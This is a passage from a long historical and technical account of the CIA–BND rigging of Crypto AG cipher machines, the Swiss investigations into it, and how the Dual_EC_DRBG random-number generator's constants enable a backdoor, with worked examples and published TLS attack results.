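Some of the biggest threats to the operation came from Crypto AG's own staff. Frutiger, the head of research until 1977, tried to repair any cipher he thought was weak. In 1974 he fixed the MCC-314, which encrypted many channels at once, after Austria and Yugoslavia had found a flaw the Germans had put in it. By late 1976 he had also repaired the CSE-280 for the Syrian army, and the NSA could no longer read the Syrians' traffic. Wagner fired him for this, which angered the CIA and NSA because they thought a resentful former employee would be more dangerous than one on the payroll.

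In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who had worked in radio astronomy. NSA officials warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and Spörndli tested the company's machines for weaknesses, and Crypto Museum credits her with breaking the HC-500 again after the NSA had repaired it. She also designed a cipher for the HC-740, a machine for encrypting computer data, and the NSA could not break her cipher. Fifty machines with it were already in production when her superiors found out. The company sold them to banks, which were not intelligence targets, and gave the rest a cipher that the NSA could break.

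Managers found it hard to explain such decisions to the people who had done the work. They let them believe that the outside designs came from the Siemens advisers, but that didn't explain why the designs were so often weaker than the ones they replaced, or why nobody was allowed to improve them. Wagner eventually told a few researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government restricted its products, and they caused less trouble afterward. Spörndli stayed for 16 years in all. He told the Post that he had sometimes thought it might be better if "the good guys" knew what dictators were planning, but that he now considers this a poor excuse.

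### How Widman made the repairs convincing

By mid-1979 Jenks had left and Frasier had died, leaving the NSA without its two main designers. The agencies needed better-hidden weaknesses and someone Crypto AG's engineers would not challenge, and that year they recruited the mathematician Widman, who met both needs. He worked out new ciphers at his regular meetings with the NSA and the ZfCh, then gave the plans to the engineers. The engineers had previously received designs from nameless outsiders, and now got them from a respected academic in their own building. Widman also reworked strong ciphers that his colleagues had designed before he arrived, and found explaining this to them the hardest part of his job.

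After Widman arrived, the partners adopted two rules for rigged ciphers, which the Post quotes from the German history. The weakness had to be undetectable by the usual statistical tests, and if someone did find it, the company had to be able to pass it off as a programming or human error. The first rule was easy to meet because such tests catch only crude faults.

Widman's new cipher for the HC-500 series appeared in 1981. It seemed to withstand even advanced known-plaintext attacks, and its main key had 20 letters instead of 10, which raised the number of possible keys from about 140 trillion to about 2 × 10^28. The longer key would have made the cipher much harder to break for an attacker who could only try every key, but the NSA and the Germans had a shortcut. Crypto Museum reports that they could read the new version as well as the old one.

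He was also good with customers. He admitted that the earlier ciphers were weak, said they dated from before his time and promised to fix them. When Chile threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek instead, he said Datotek would never get an export licence. He could be sure of this because the NSA had a say in the decision. He also promised the Chileans a cipher of their own, and they stayed with Crypto AG.

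Widman faced his hardest test after the Falklands War of 1982, when the Argentines concluded that the British had been reading their messages. He flew to Buenos Aires and told them that the leak probably came from an old analogue voice scrambler that was known to be insecure. This was plausible, because Argentina did use insecure scramblers from both Datotek and Crypto AG. He also insisted, falsely, that the HC-500 machines were unbreakable. The Argentines accepted his explanation and went on buying rigged machines.

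Dover and Aldrich doubt that Argentina was simply fooled. They suggest that competent Argentine codebreakers would have realised that the Americans approved of the repairs, and that the government minded American eavesdropping less than Chilean eavesdropping. The Navy's behaviour in 1979 partly supports this, since it cared a great deal about its neighbours' messages. But this does not explain why Argentina stayed with Crypto AG after 1982, when American access had become far more dangerous to it. Widman's bluff explains that decision better, although the main evidence for it comes from the CIA, which had good reason to admire his performance.

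The Egyptians were not persuaded and kept complaining, but when Widman questioned them, they criticised features that had nothing to do with security, and he realised they were guessing. They eventually bought from Mils Electronic, an Austrian firm also under the influence of Western intelligence.

### How much the agencies could read

The figures for the operation's success come from the leaked CIA and German histories. In 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted. The agencies estimated that it would have read 29% or less without Crypto AG, so the operation accounted for roughly half of the messages it could read. The Post reported that Crypto AG at times, including during the 1980s, accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded. The two shares are similar, though they measure slightly different things.

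Crypto Museum also gives the share of intercepted traffic that the NSA could read around 1980, by type of machine:

| Machine | Share read |
|---|---|
| New machines from Gretag, an independent Swiss rival | 7% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines | 82% |
| Crypto AG's electronic machines | 96% |

Customers' traffic therefore became much easier to read when they replaced a CX-52 with one of the company's modern electronic machines. The agencies gained this advantage by designing the cipher themselves. Restricted sales and poor manuals had still left about half of the CX-52's traffic unreadable, but the customer's skill made almost no difference to the security of the electronic ciphers.

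Iran was the most productive target. Crypto Museum reports that the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, or 80% to 90% of the country's traffic. The Post gives almost the same number but for the whole of Iran's war with Iraq, from 1980 to 1988. That would be only six or seven messages a day, which seems low for most of the traffic of a large country at war, so the messages more likely came from 1988 alone.

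These are the agencies' own figures, and the estimate of what they would have read without Crypto AG can only be a guess. The figures also give the number of messages without showing how many were important. The agencies did not expect the yield to last. By the late 1980s, academic research on cryptography had spread so widely that the NSA expected it to become harder to design ciphers that it could break but outside experts could not. Some customers had also begun to make their own equipment. Saddam Hussein insisted on Iraqi products, and Crypto AG lost most of its business in Iraq.

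## What the Swiss authorities knew about Crypto AG

In 1977 a former insider told the Swiss police who secretly controlled Crypto AG. A salesman and several newspapers made similar accusations in the 1990s. By then the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew they were true, but it told neither the police nor its own minister.

### A warning in 1977

The GPDel identifies the insider only as Crypto AG's former head of research and development, a description that fits Peter Frutiger. The insider told the federal police, through army officers he knew from military service, that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it weaken machines meant for foreign customers.

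The police asked the army's signals office for help. In April 1979 the office proposed obtaining a suspect machine abroad, but this took so long that the police chief put off a formal investigation. A machine from a neighbouring state arrived in 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor refute the insider's specific accusation. The circuitry did not match the description in the user manual, so the office could not rule out manipulation. It then began checking the machines Switzerland itself used, and had no staff left for the police inquiry.

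### The arrest of Hans Bühler

According to the Washington Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries* (2020), Iran's suspicions went back to 1986, when President Reagan spoke publicly of evidence that Libya had ordered the bombing of a West Berlin disco. Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto AG machines. In March 1992 the Iranians arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman on his 25th trip to the country, and held him for nine months. He later said that they questioned him for five hours a day, strapped him to wooden benches and threatened to beat him. He did not know that the machines were rigged.

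Bühler came home in January 1993. The federal police questioned him that month but took no further action. In the spring Crypto AG dismissed him and reportedly demanded that he repay the $1 million paid for his release. He took his suspicions to the press, and current and former colleagues supported him. An anonymous engineer said he had seen Americans and Germans tampering with the machines 15 years earlier.

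The Washington Post reports that the publicity led at least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, to cancel or suspend their contracts with the company. Iran, which had made the arrest, resumed buying almost immediately.

### A police inquiry that could not find the owner

In March 1994, with more press reports about to appear, the federal police began a second inquiry. They interviewed Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two of them could describe any manipulation of the machines, and the rest knew only rumours. The police found hints that the company sold two grades of encryption. But they traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, and they admitted in their final report of 3 May 1995 that they had not identified the owners. They found too little evidence to open criminal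 proceedings.

In May 1994 the justice ministry's secretary general also urged Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on Crypto AG's board, to help establish who owned the firm. According to *Minerva* and other files that the GPDel obtained, the management had told Stucky that spring who owned it. In 2020 he denied having known. *Minerva* also claims that he told the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger. Villiger thinks he discussed the company with Stucky but does not remember hearing who owned it, and the GPDel could not establish what was said.

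The GPDel found no sign that politicians had obstructed the police. However, the foreign intelligence service had misled the police by saying it had no indication that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, although it had known since autumn 1993 who owned the firm.

In July 1997 the police sent Crypto AG a letter, which the company had requested, summarising their inconclusive findings. The company could use it to reassure worried customers.

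### Accusations in the press

In a series on the NSA, the Baltimore Sun accused the agency of rigging Crypto AG's machines. The series ran from 3 to 15 December 1995, according to IRE (2025), an association of investigative journalists. The company answered with a two-page statement. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a summary posted to an internet mailing list, quotes the statement as calling the allegations "pure invention" and "old hearsay" that repeated tales at least 25 years old. The company also hinted that the rumours were a ploy to harass it.

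Der Spiegel (1996) then came close to the full story. A former employee, under a false name, told the magazine he had to clear his designs with the German cipher authority, which prescribed how the machines generated their codes. The magazine added that NSA staff regularly visited the company. It also described a secret BND discussion in October 1970 about merging a Swiss competitor with Crypto AG and using Siemens to get the Swedish firm Ericsson out of the cipher business.

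In the 1990s, readers had to decide whether to believe anonymous witnesses or a company that denied everything, and the police had been unable to prove who was right. The leaked histories later confirmed the central charge.

### What the intelligence service kept to itself

The Swiss foreign intelligence service found out who owned Crypto AG and also set out to break the firm's weak machines itself, collecting technical details and customer lists. After it became a civilian agency in 2001, it could keep this access only because the Americans agreed. A satellite interception system called Onyx, fully operational from 2006, supplied more foreign messages.

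The GPDel concluded that Switzerland had benefited. The delegation knew of specific cases in which decrypted messages were very useful to the authorities and the army, and the expertise gave the Swiss something to trade with other intelligence services. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that delegation member Philippe Bauer singled out the affair in which Libya held Swiss hostages.

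At any time, only the director and one or two others in the service knew about the operation. In 2010 the service merged with the domestic service to form the Federal Intelligence Service, whose first director, Markus Seiler, heard that year about Crypto AG's weak machines. In 2017 his staff explained why the Swiss could break them, but he refused a written note on the subject. His successor, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, ordered a review in 2019. That August he told the defence minister, Viola Amherd, about the operation, which the service had not disclosed to any of her predecessors. The service completed the review in September, but she did not see it until February 2020, after the story had become public.

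The parliamentary overseers, the GPDel, had also missed clues. In 1994 they read a police letter that mentioned the German capital in Crypto AG and the two grades of encryption but, as far as the files show, they asked no further questions. In 2007 they received a fact sheet stating that many manufacturers built weaknesses into machines for certain customers, and that the United States and some allies were behind this, but nobody told them that a company in Switzerland was involved. The GPDel records both episodes without criticising its own role.

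### The files

In December 2019, intelligence staff found eight boxes of Crypto AG files in a former army bunker. Nine days later, the defence ministry told the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, that hardly any official documents existed. The government then appointed a retired federal judge, Niklaus Oberholzer, to investigate what it considered a historical matter. He started work without access to *Minerva* and without being told about the boxes. The GPDel opened its own inquiry in February 2020 and took over Oberholzer's.

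The delegation also criticised the service for destroying files between 2011 and 2014, when the rules required it to keep them for 45 years. The old domestic service had held these files, which came from foreign partner services, and there is no evidence that they concerned Crypto AG. The foreign service's Crypto AG files all survived, which the delegation called a stroke of luck. It could not be sure that all the relevant police files had survived.

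### Why Switzerland shared responsibility

The GPDel divided the service's conduct into two periods. In the first, the service secretly gathered information about Crypto AG. The law allowed this as a way of reading foreign messages, but the service should have given its evidence to the police. It had no authority to decide that good relations with the Americans mattered more than a criminal inquiry.

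The delegation reasoned that once the Americans agreed to share technical knowledge, the Swiss went from spying on the company to cooperating with a foreign service. The law also allowed this, and the government had approved regular contacts with the American agency. The Americans also understood that Swiss knowledge of the operation helped to protect it. Because the two services acted by mutual agreement, Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. The delegation rejected the Swiss service's leaders' claim that no cooperation existed, calling it legally wrong and an excuse for not informing their superiors.

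This reasoning also made the operation harder to prosecute. A foreign service that uses a Swiss firm to spy on other states may be committing a crime, but under current law it is not an offence if Swiss intelligence takes part. The delegation therefore objected mainly on political grounds, saying that ministers should have weighed the risks to Swiss foreign policy, the economy and the firm's unwitting employees.

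### The export licences and the criminal case

On 20 December 2019 the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, had the export authority, SECO, suspend the general export licences of two successor companies. SECO had granted one of these licences 17 days earlier. The GPDel found the suspension unlawful and thought its purpose was to avoid bad press. The government replied that there were real doubts about the firms' internal export controls and that the firms could still apply for individual licences.

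In February 2020 SECO filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown. It argued that a machine with weak encryption also had a codebreaking function, which Crypto AG should have declared. The delegation replied that a weak machine doesn't help its buyer break codes and only helps outsiders read the buyer's messages. It also noted that export controls covered only strong encryption, so on SECO's reading the same weakness would both exempt a machine from licensing and require a licence for it.

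The federal prosecutor had advised against the complaint. Police nevertheless seized almost 400 devices, and in June 2020 the government authorised a prosecution and put 15 export applications on hold until the case ended. Prosecutors dropped it on 8 December 2020. According to the government's reply to the GPDel, the prosecutors accepted that Crypto AG had exported machines whose messages intelligence services could read, but found that Swiss cooperation with those services had been lawful since 2002. SECO approved all the pending applications on 30 December.

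### The government's reply

The delegation made twelve recommendations. The Federal Council answered them on 26 May 2021, and its main replies were:

| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Give the defence minister her own means of getting the facts in an intelligence affair | Rejected |
| Inform the government when Swiss intelligence works with a foreign partner through a Swiss company | Partly accepted, with criteria to cover other politically sensitive operations too |
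| Buy no encryption from foreign suppliers | Accepted as far as possible |
| Keep enough expertise in the army to test the encryption the government buys | Accepted |
| Keep an overview of past operations and sources | Accepted, with some legal questions to settle |
| Consult the delegation before filing criminal complaints about matters it is investigating | Rejected |

The government argued that the service already had to report all its operations to the minister every year, that a few officials had hidden this one, and that more committees would not have stopped them. This explains the years before 2019 well, but not why the service withheld its review from a minister who already knew about the affair.

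The ban on foreign encryption had practical limits. Federal employees use iPhones, and every encryption product then used for the two lower levels of classified information came from abroad. Only one Swiss-controlled firm still sold encryption. According to the reply to the GPDel, secret Swiss designs also had practically no advantage over open-source ones, because experts had to check both kinds.

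The Swiss government also pointed out that few countries had complained, and concluded that the affair had not damaged Switzerland's credibility. The small number of complaints is weak evidence, since a government that bought rigged machines has little reason to draw attention to the purchase.

### Maximator

Germany had also let other European services benefit from the operation. In *Maximator*, Jacobs (2020) revealed the alliance of that name, in which Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France cooperated on intercepting and decrypting messages. Denmark started the alliance in 1976. The Germans gave their partners information about rigged machines, including Crypto AG's. *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) describes a BND employee's handwritten note, which a German newspaper published in July 2020 and which gives details of two European alliances.

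Maximator also affected countries outside the alliance. Corfield (2020) reports that Dutch intelligence helped Britain's GCHQ break Argentine codes during the Falklands War. According to Computable, a Belgian technology publication, Maximator could also read Belgian messages sent with Crypto AG machines. The BND had objected to rigging machines for NATO allies, yet it gave its partners the means to read messages from Belgium, one of those allies.

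Switzerland did not belong to Maximator, but it was one of at least eight governments that had learned of the weaknesses by the mid-1990s and could gain from keeping quiet. The others included Maximator's five members, Britain and the United States.

### Omnisec

The Swiss government also bought machines from Crypto AG, but according to every check that the GPDel learned of, none of them was weak. Army specialists could inspect the machines and even influence their designs, and they knew what to look for because the intelligence service knew about the weak ciphers.

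Another Swiss manufacturer did sell the government insecure machines. The delegation's report does not name it, but in November 2020 the broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec, which had operated from 1987 to 2018. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) summarises SRF's findings that the weak devices came from Omnisec's 500 series and that the buyers included both Swiss intelligence services and the bank UBS. The delegation calls the machines insecure but does not say who weakened them or whether it was deliberate.

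The defence ministry learned of the problem between 2002 and 2008 and fixed it. The foreign intelligence service kept the minister informed about this throughout, but did not tell him that in the same years it was using Crypto AG's weak ciphers to read other governments' messages.

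## How the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG can make its output predictable

NIST published the whole Dual EC algorithm in 2006, including the two constants that make a back door possible, whereas Crypto AG's customers could not study the ciphers inside their machines. The constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knows a certain number linking them can calculate all of the generator's later output from a short stretch of it.

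### Multiplying points

An elliptic curve is the set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2. Cryptographers use only whole numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime, keeping just the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 17, the point (5, 1) lies on this curve. The right-hand side is 125 + 10 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 1² is also 1.

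Adding two points on the curve, (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂), gives a third:

1. Calculate the slope *m* = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁). To add a point to itself, use *m* = (3*x*₁² + 2) / 2*y*₁ instead.
2. The new *x* is *m*² − *x*₁ − *x*₂.
3. The new *y* is *m*(*x*₁ − new *x*) − *y*₁.

Let Q be the point (5, 1). To double it, start with the slope, 77/2. The remainder of 77 is 9, and dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 leaves 1. So *m* is 81, which leaves 13. The new *x* is 169 − 10 = 159, which leaves 6, and the new *y* is 13 × (5 − 6) − 1 = −14, which is the same as 3. Therefore 2Q = (6, 3). Adding Q again gives 3Q = (10, 6), and so on through all the points on the curve:

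| *s* | *s*Q | *s* | *s*Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 18 | (5, 16) |
| 2 | (6, 3) | 17 | (6, 14) |
| 3 | (10, 6) | 16 | (10, 11) |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 15 | (3, 16) |
| 5 | (9, 16) | 14 | (9, 1) |
| 6 | (16, 13) | 13 | (16, 4) |
| 7 | (0, 6) | 12 | (0, 11) |
| 8 | (13, 7) | 11 | (13, 10) |
| 9 | (7, 6) | 10 | (7, 11) |

The next multiple, 19Q, is a special zero point, after which the series starts again. The two points in each row have the same *x* and opposite *y*.

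A computer can quickly multiply a point by a large number by repeated doubling. To find 100Q, it doubles Q six times to get 64Q, then adds 32Q and 4Q, which it calculated along the way. Finding the multiplier from Q and a multiple of Q is harder, and is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. On the small curve, a reader can look up the multiplier in the table. Dual EC normally uses a curve called P-256, which has about 2^256 points, and no published method can solve the problem there in any practical time.

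### The generator

Dual EC keeps a secret number *s*, its state. Writing *x*(…) for the *x*-coordinate of a point, each step does two things:

- It outputs *r* = *x*(*s*Q).
- It replaces the state with *s*′ = *x*(*s*P).

Someone who sees *r* can't work back to *s* without solving the discrete logarithm problem, and so seems unable to find the next state. Even with every known optimisation, the generator takes about a hundred times as long to run as the others in the same standard, which use ordinary ciphers or hash functions.

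In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers showed how to get around the hard problem. In a short conference talk, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that P must be some multiple of Q. Suppose an attacker knows the multiplier *d*, so that P = *d*Q. The attacker takes an output *r* and uses the curve's equation to find the point that it came from, *s*Q. Multiplying that point by *d* gives

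*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P.

The *x*-coordinate of *s*P is the next state. The attacker never learns *s* and doesn't need it.

On the small curve, take *d* = 7, so P = 7Q = (0, 6), and let the state be 3. The generator calculates 3Q = (10, 6) and outputs 10. It then calculates 3P = 21Q. Since 19Q is zero, this equals 2Q = (6, 3), so the next state is 6.

The attacker sees only the output, 10. Putting *x* = 10 into the equation gives *y*² = 2, and the square roots of 2 modulo 17 are 6 and 11. Multiplying (10, 6) by 7 gives (6, 3), and multiplying (10, 11) by 7 gives (6, 14). Both results have an *x*-coordinate of 6, so the next state is 6. The attacker can now compute the generator's later outputs, starting with the *x*-coordinate of 6Q, which is 16.

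A designer who wants this power doesn't have to solve the hard problem either. In the standard, P is the curve's usual starting point, so the designer would pick a secret number *e*, publish Q = *e*P, and quickly calculate *d* by dividing 1 by *e* modulo the number of points. In the example, *d* is 7 and *e* is 11, because 7 × 11 = 77, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19.

### The 16 missing bits

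On P-256, the real generator drops the first 16 bits of the 256-bit *x*-coordinate and outputs the other 240, or 30 bytes. The attacker must therefore try up to 2^16 = 65,536 possible values for the missing bits. About half of these give a point on the curve, which leaves around 32,768 candidates for the next state. To find the right one, the attacker runs the generator from each candidate and compares the result with the next few bytes of the real output.

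Shumow and Ferguson tested this on P-256 using their own Q, whose multiplier they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. In December 2013, Aris Adamantiadis published working code for the attack in *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor*, using his own constants. The attack took 18.5 seconds on one processor core.

Discarding more bits would have stopped the attack. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping about half of the *x*-coordinate, which would force an attacker to try about 2^128 values for the missing bits instead of 2^16. They also suggested generating a random Q for each copy of the generator, so that nobody could prepare one key for all of them.

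### Whether anyone has the key

A suitable *d* exists for any choice of P and Q, even an honest one, because the number of points on P-256 is prime. On such a curve, any nonzero point is a multiple of any other. The small curve also has a prime number of points (18 plus the zero point makes 19).

The mathematics does not show whether anyone knows the secret number *e*. A designer could have picked *e*, published Q and then destroyed *e*, and Q would be the same as if the designer had kept it. The NSA supplied both points, and the standard did not explain the origin of Q. Shumow and Ferguson wrote that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a back door and did not know whether the designer had the secret number.

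Someone who has *d* could prove that they have it by predicting some output, but nobody can prove that they don't have it. The designer could have avoided this doubt by deriving Q from a public phrase with a hash function, which scrambles any input into an unpredictable number. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation, and even the designer would have had to solve the discrete logarithm problem to learn *d*.

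### Breaking web connections

The attack needs some of the generator's raw output. Generators mostly produce secrets, but many programs also send random numbers unencrypted. The most important example is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web connections. At the start of a connection, the server sends 28 random bytes called the server random, along with a session ID of up to 32 bytes, which is often random too. In the usual form of key exchange, the server also generates a secret number and sends a public value calculated from it. The client does the same, and each side combines its own secret with the other's public value to compute a shared key.

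If the server gets all these numbers from Dual EC, an eavesdropper who knows *d* can recover the generator's state from the public bytes, run it forward to find the server's secret, and check the guess against the server's public value. The eavesdropper then calculates the shared key and reads the connection. The attack requires no interference with the traffic and works just as well on a recording made years earlier.

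In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on four widely used software libraries. Two were the C and Java versions of BSAFE, a product of the American company RSA Security. The others were Microsoft's SChannel, which is part of Windows, and a validated edition of OpenSSL. Since the researchers didn't know *d* for the official points, they replaced Q in each library with a point whose multiplier they had chosen. They then recorded connections and attacked them with a cluster of 16 processors.

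| Library | Attacker's starting point | Longest recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | Session ID and server random | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Server random | 64 minutes |
| SChannel | Server random from an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| SChannel | Session ID from the same connection | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, repaired | Session ID, with the process number and a counter known | About 1 second |
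| OpenSSL, repaired | Session ID, with only the counter known | 83 minutes |

Small programming decisions cause these differences. BSAFE for C saves unused random bytes for later, so the session ID and the server random form one continuous stretch of 60 bytes. That stretch always contains a complete 30-byte block, and the attacker only has to try 30 starting positions. BSAFE for Java doesn't take its session ID from Dual EC, so the attacker sees only the 28 bytes of the server random and has to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16, or about 4.3 billion possibilities.

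SChannel generates its secret before the server random, so the attacker has to start from an earlier connection or from the session ID. SChannel alters the first four bytes of the session ID before sending it, which is why the attack takes three hours. But SChannel reuses the same secret for up to two hours, so one successful attack lets the attacker decrypt every connection that used it.

Dual EC did not work in OpenSSL because a faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started. The product had still passed validation, because the fault did not appear in test mode. The researchers fixed it to see what would happen if a manufacturer had quietly done the same. The repaired version mixes the time, a counter and the program's process number into the state before each request, and the attacker has to guess any of these values they don't know. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles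 the 83 minutes the attack otherwise takes.

For most of these attacks, the electricity would cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar per connection. If a server also signed its messages with the Digital Signature Algorithm or its elliptic-curve version, breaking one connection revealed its long-term signing key, which would let the attacker impersonate it. Checkoway and colleagues concluded that the holder of *d* could attack chosen targets in every case they examined, and could probably read all traffic from BSAFE for C. Doing the same with the other libraries would depend on the attacker's computing power.

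Bernstein and colleagues quote a May 2014 talk in which Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said he had dared critics to generate their own parameters and recover something "in real life", and that no one had done so. The study's researchers had done this and posted their results the month before.

It is much less clear how many real connections were exposed. Only the two BSAFE libraries used Dual EC by default. The researchers scanned servers across the internet and got the data they needed from 21.8 million. Only 720 of those showed the marks of BSAFE for Java. About 2.7 million appeared to run SChannel, but Windows does not use Dual EC unless someone selects it. The scan could not count BSAFE for C, the easiest target, because it has no distinguishing mark in its normal configuration.

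### The extra step of March 2007

NIST's first version of the standard, from June 2006, hindered anyone holding *d* by letting programs supply additional input, such as the time, whenever they requested random bytes. The generator scrambled this input and combined it with the state bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, before it did anything else.

Suppose the small generator has just output 10 from the state 3, and the next request comes with an input that scrambles to 1. Combining 3 and 1 in this way gives 2, so the generator calculates 2P = (9, 1) and its state becomes 9. The attacker has recovered 3P from the output but doesn't know 3. On a curve of realistic size, even an attacker who has guessed the input correctly has no evident way to get from 3P to 2P.

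In March 2007 NIST added a step that replaces *s* with *x*(*s*P) once more at the end of each request. In the example, the state changes from 3 to 6 before the new input arrives, and 6 is the number the attacker can calculate. Combining 6 with the new input, 1, gives 7, and 7P = (13, 10), so the next state is 13. The attacker can follow every step if they can guess the input.

The official purpose of the extra step was "backtracking resistance". In the 2006 version, a thief who steals the state right after a request can recalculate the numbers just released, and the extra step prevents this. Bernstein and colleagues argue that mixing in fresh input immediately after the output, and then updating the state, would have prevented it too, and would have been simpler and faster. That change would also have left the obstacle in place.

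*Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014), a page on the Dual EC DRBG website by some of the same researchers, offers a theory of how the change came about. In this theory, the NSA's original design had no additional input. NIST added it to match the other generators in the standard, unaware that it interfered with a back door, and the NSA later persuaded NIST to make the change, which undid the interference. This fits the sequence of events, but the researchers present it only as a theory.

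The change also mattered less for TLS than expected. It helps the attacker only when the input is guessable and the attacker sees no more than 30 bytes from a single request. None of the attacks in the 2014 study depended on it. The attack on OpenSSL came close, but OpenSSL requests 32 bytes at once for the session ID, which gives the attacker another method. Microsoft's programmers seem to have left the extra step out by mistake, since SChannel calculates the new state and then discards it. The omission made the attack slightly faster because SChannel uses no additional input.

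### Extended Random

An eavesdropper on a TLS connection can normally see 28 bytes of the server random, two fewer than a full block of Dual EC output. An extension proposed in April 2008 would have exposed at least a full block. *Extended Random Values for TLS* (Rescorla and Salter, 2009) describes how the two sides could exchange much longer public random values. Eric Rescorla was a consultant, Margaret Salter worked for the NSA, and the US Department of Defense paid for the work.

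Longer random values are harmless unless they come from Dual EC. In that case, the attacker has to guess only 16 bits instead of 32, which cuts the work by a factor of 65,536. Longer values also make the attack feasible on the standard's two larger curves, where output blocks are 46 or 63 bytes long and the usual 28 bytes leave far too much to guess.

The proposal justified the extra length with "cryptographic parity", the idea that public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues found no basis for this. By their calculation, a server that generated a billion billion 28-byte values would have less than one chance in 10^31 of repeating one. They knew of no attack that came close to exploiting the existing length.

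Ptacek (2015), in *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?*, agrees that the parity argument makes no sense and believes that Dual EC has a back door, but he leans against the view that Extended Random was part of the plan. He counts five related proposals between 2006 and 2012, most of which openly involved the government from the start. Most were also meant for government systems rather than the public internet, so popular software was unlikely to enable them. An earlier proposal by the same two authors gave a more plausible reason, that some government applications needed to mix structured data into their keys. For a similar proposal in 2010, an outside engineer insisted that the additional bytes be random. Ptacek still considers Extended Random's timing and its usefulness to an attacker strong evidence that it was part of the plan, but he sees no sign that Rescorla knew of any such purpose.

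The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, never adopted Extended Random, but RSA Security built it into BSAFE anyway. Checkoway and colleagues found the code in the Java version, switched off by a single setting. In 2014 they had no evidence that a working version had ever reached customers. The only hint that one had was an earlier survey of internet traffic, in which about one connection in 77,000 requested the extension.

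The evidence came by accident three years later, when the Chrome browser began using a new version of TLS and could no longer connect to some Canon printers. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, traced the fault to BSAFE. The printers' copy of the library had Extended Random switched on and identified it by the number 40, which the new version of TLS used for something else.

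Matthew Green, who co-wrote the 2014 study, explained why this mattered in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* (2017). Before the discovery, one could suppose that RSA Security had supplied the feature only in special versions for the US government, which would have little reason to spy on itself. Finding it in ordinary office printers made that innocent explanation harder to defend, along with Ptacek's point that the proposals were confined to government use. The discovery doesn't show who asked for the feature or why. Green doubts that the NSA was interested in printers. He thinks that whatever devices it was targeting have probably gone out of use, while printers survive for years with software that nobody updates.

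## How Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard and stayed one

Dual EC became part of an international standard in 2005 and a US government standard in 2006. By then, several people involved in the work knew that whoever chose P and Q could hold a key to the output. Two Microsoft cryptographers announced the problem in 2007, but NIST kept the generator in its standard and manufacturers kept shipping it. That changed only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Much of the earlier history is known from internal emails, drafts and meeting notes that NIST released in response to freedom-of-information requests. NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016) collects them on one web page.

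### ANSI, ISO and NIST

Work on the standard began at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), whose committee for banking standards took up random-number generation around 1998 but got little done until 2003. That year Dual EC entered the draft, and John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, joined the project. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) confirms that the NSA provided Dual EC. The NSA also provided a hash-based generator, which NIST modified extensively, and NIST designed two more. The other three generators have not attracted the same suspicion.

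The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was already well into drafting its own random-number standard, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on its 2003 draft, 19 approved it, and most of the 150 or so comments asked for small corrections. The United States objected to the whole document. It proposed the ANSI text as a replacement and attached 153 pages of it, including Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. The Americans conceded that ANSI had not approved this text either. ISO agreed to the proposal, and its 2005 standard included Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues, who call this a "rather blunt takeover", reconstructed the episode from ISO's records.

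NIST began its own version in 2005, using nearly the same text as ANSI's. One reason, according to Kelsey's *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, was that the public could not see ANSI's documents, which made it hard to get comments from academics. NIST published a draft that December, allowed six and a half weeks for comments, and issued the standard, Special Publication 800-90, in June 2006. Dual EC was one of its four approved generators. ANSI approved its standard the following year.

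*Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) argues that the NSA cleverly avoided early scrutiny by going to ANSI and ISO first. ANSI membership costs so much that few universities join, and ISO admits only national standards bodies. This route certainly limited early scrutiny, but it is less clear that the NSA chose it for that reason. ANSI's project began five years before Dual EC entered it, so nobody set up ANSI's closed committee to hide the algorithm. The American move at ISO looks more deliberate, because ISO already had a draft that most countries were willing to accept.

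### The emails about Q

NIST had presented the ANSI work at a public workshop in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust described Dual EC. He admitted it was slow but claimed it offered "increased assurance" in return.

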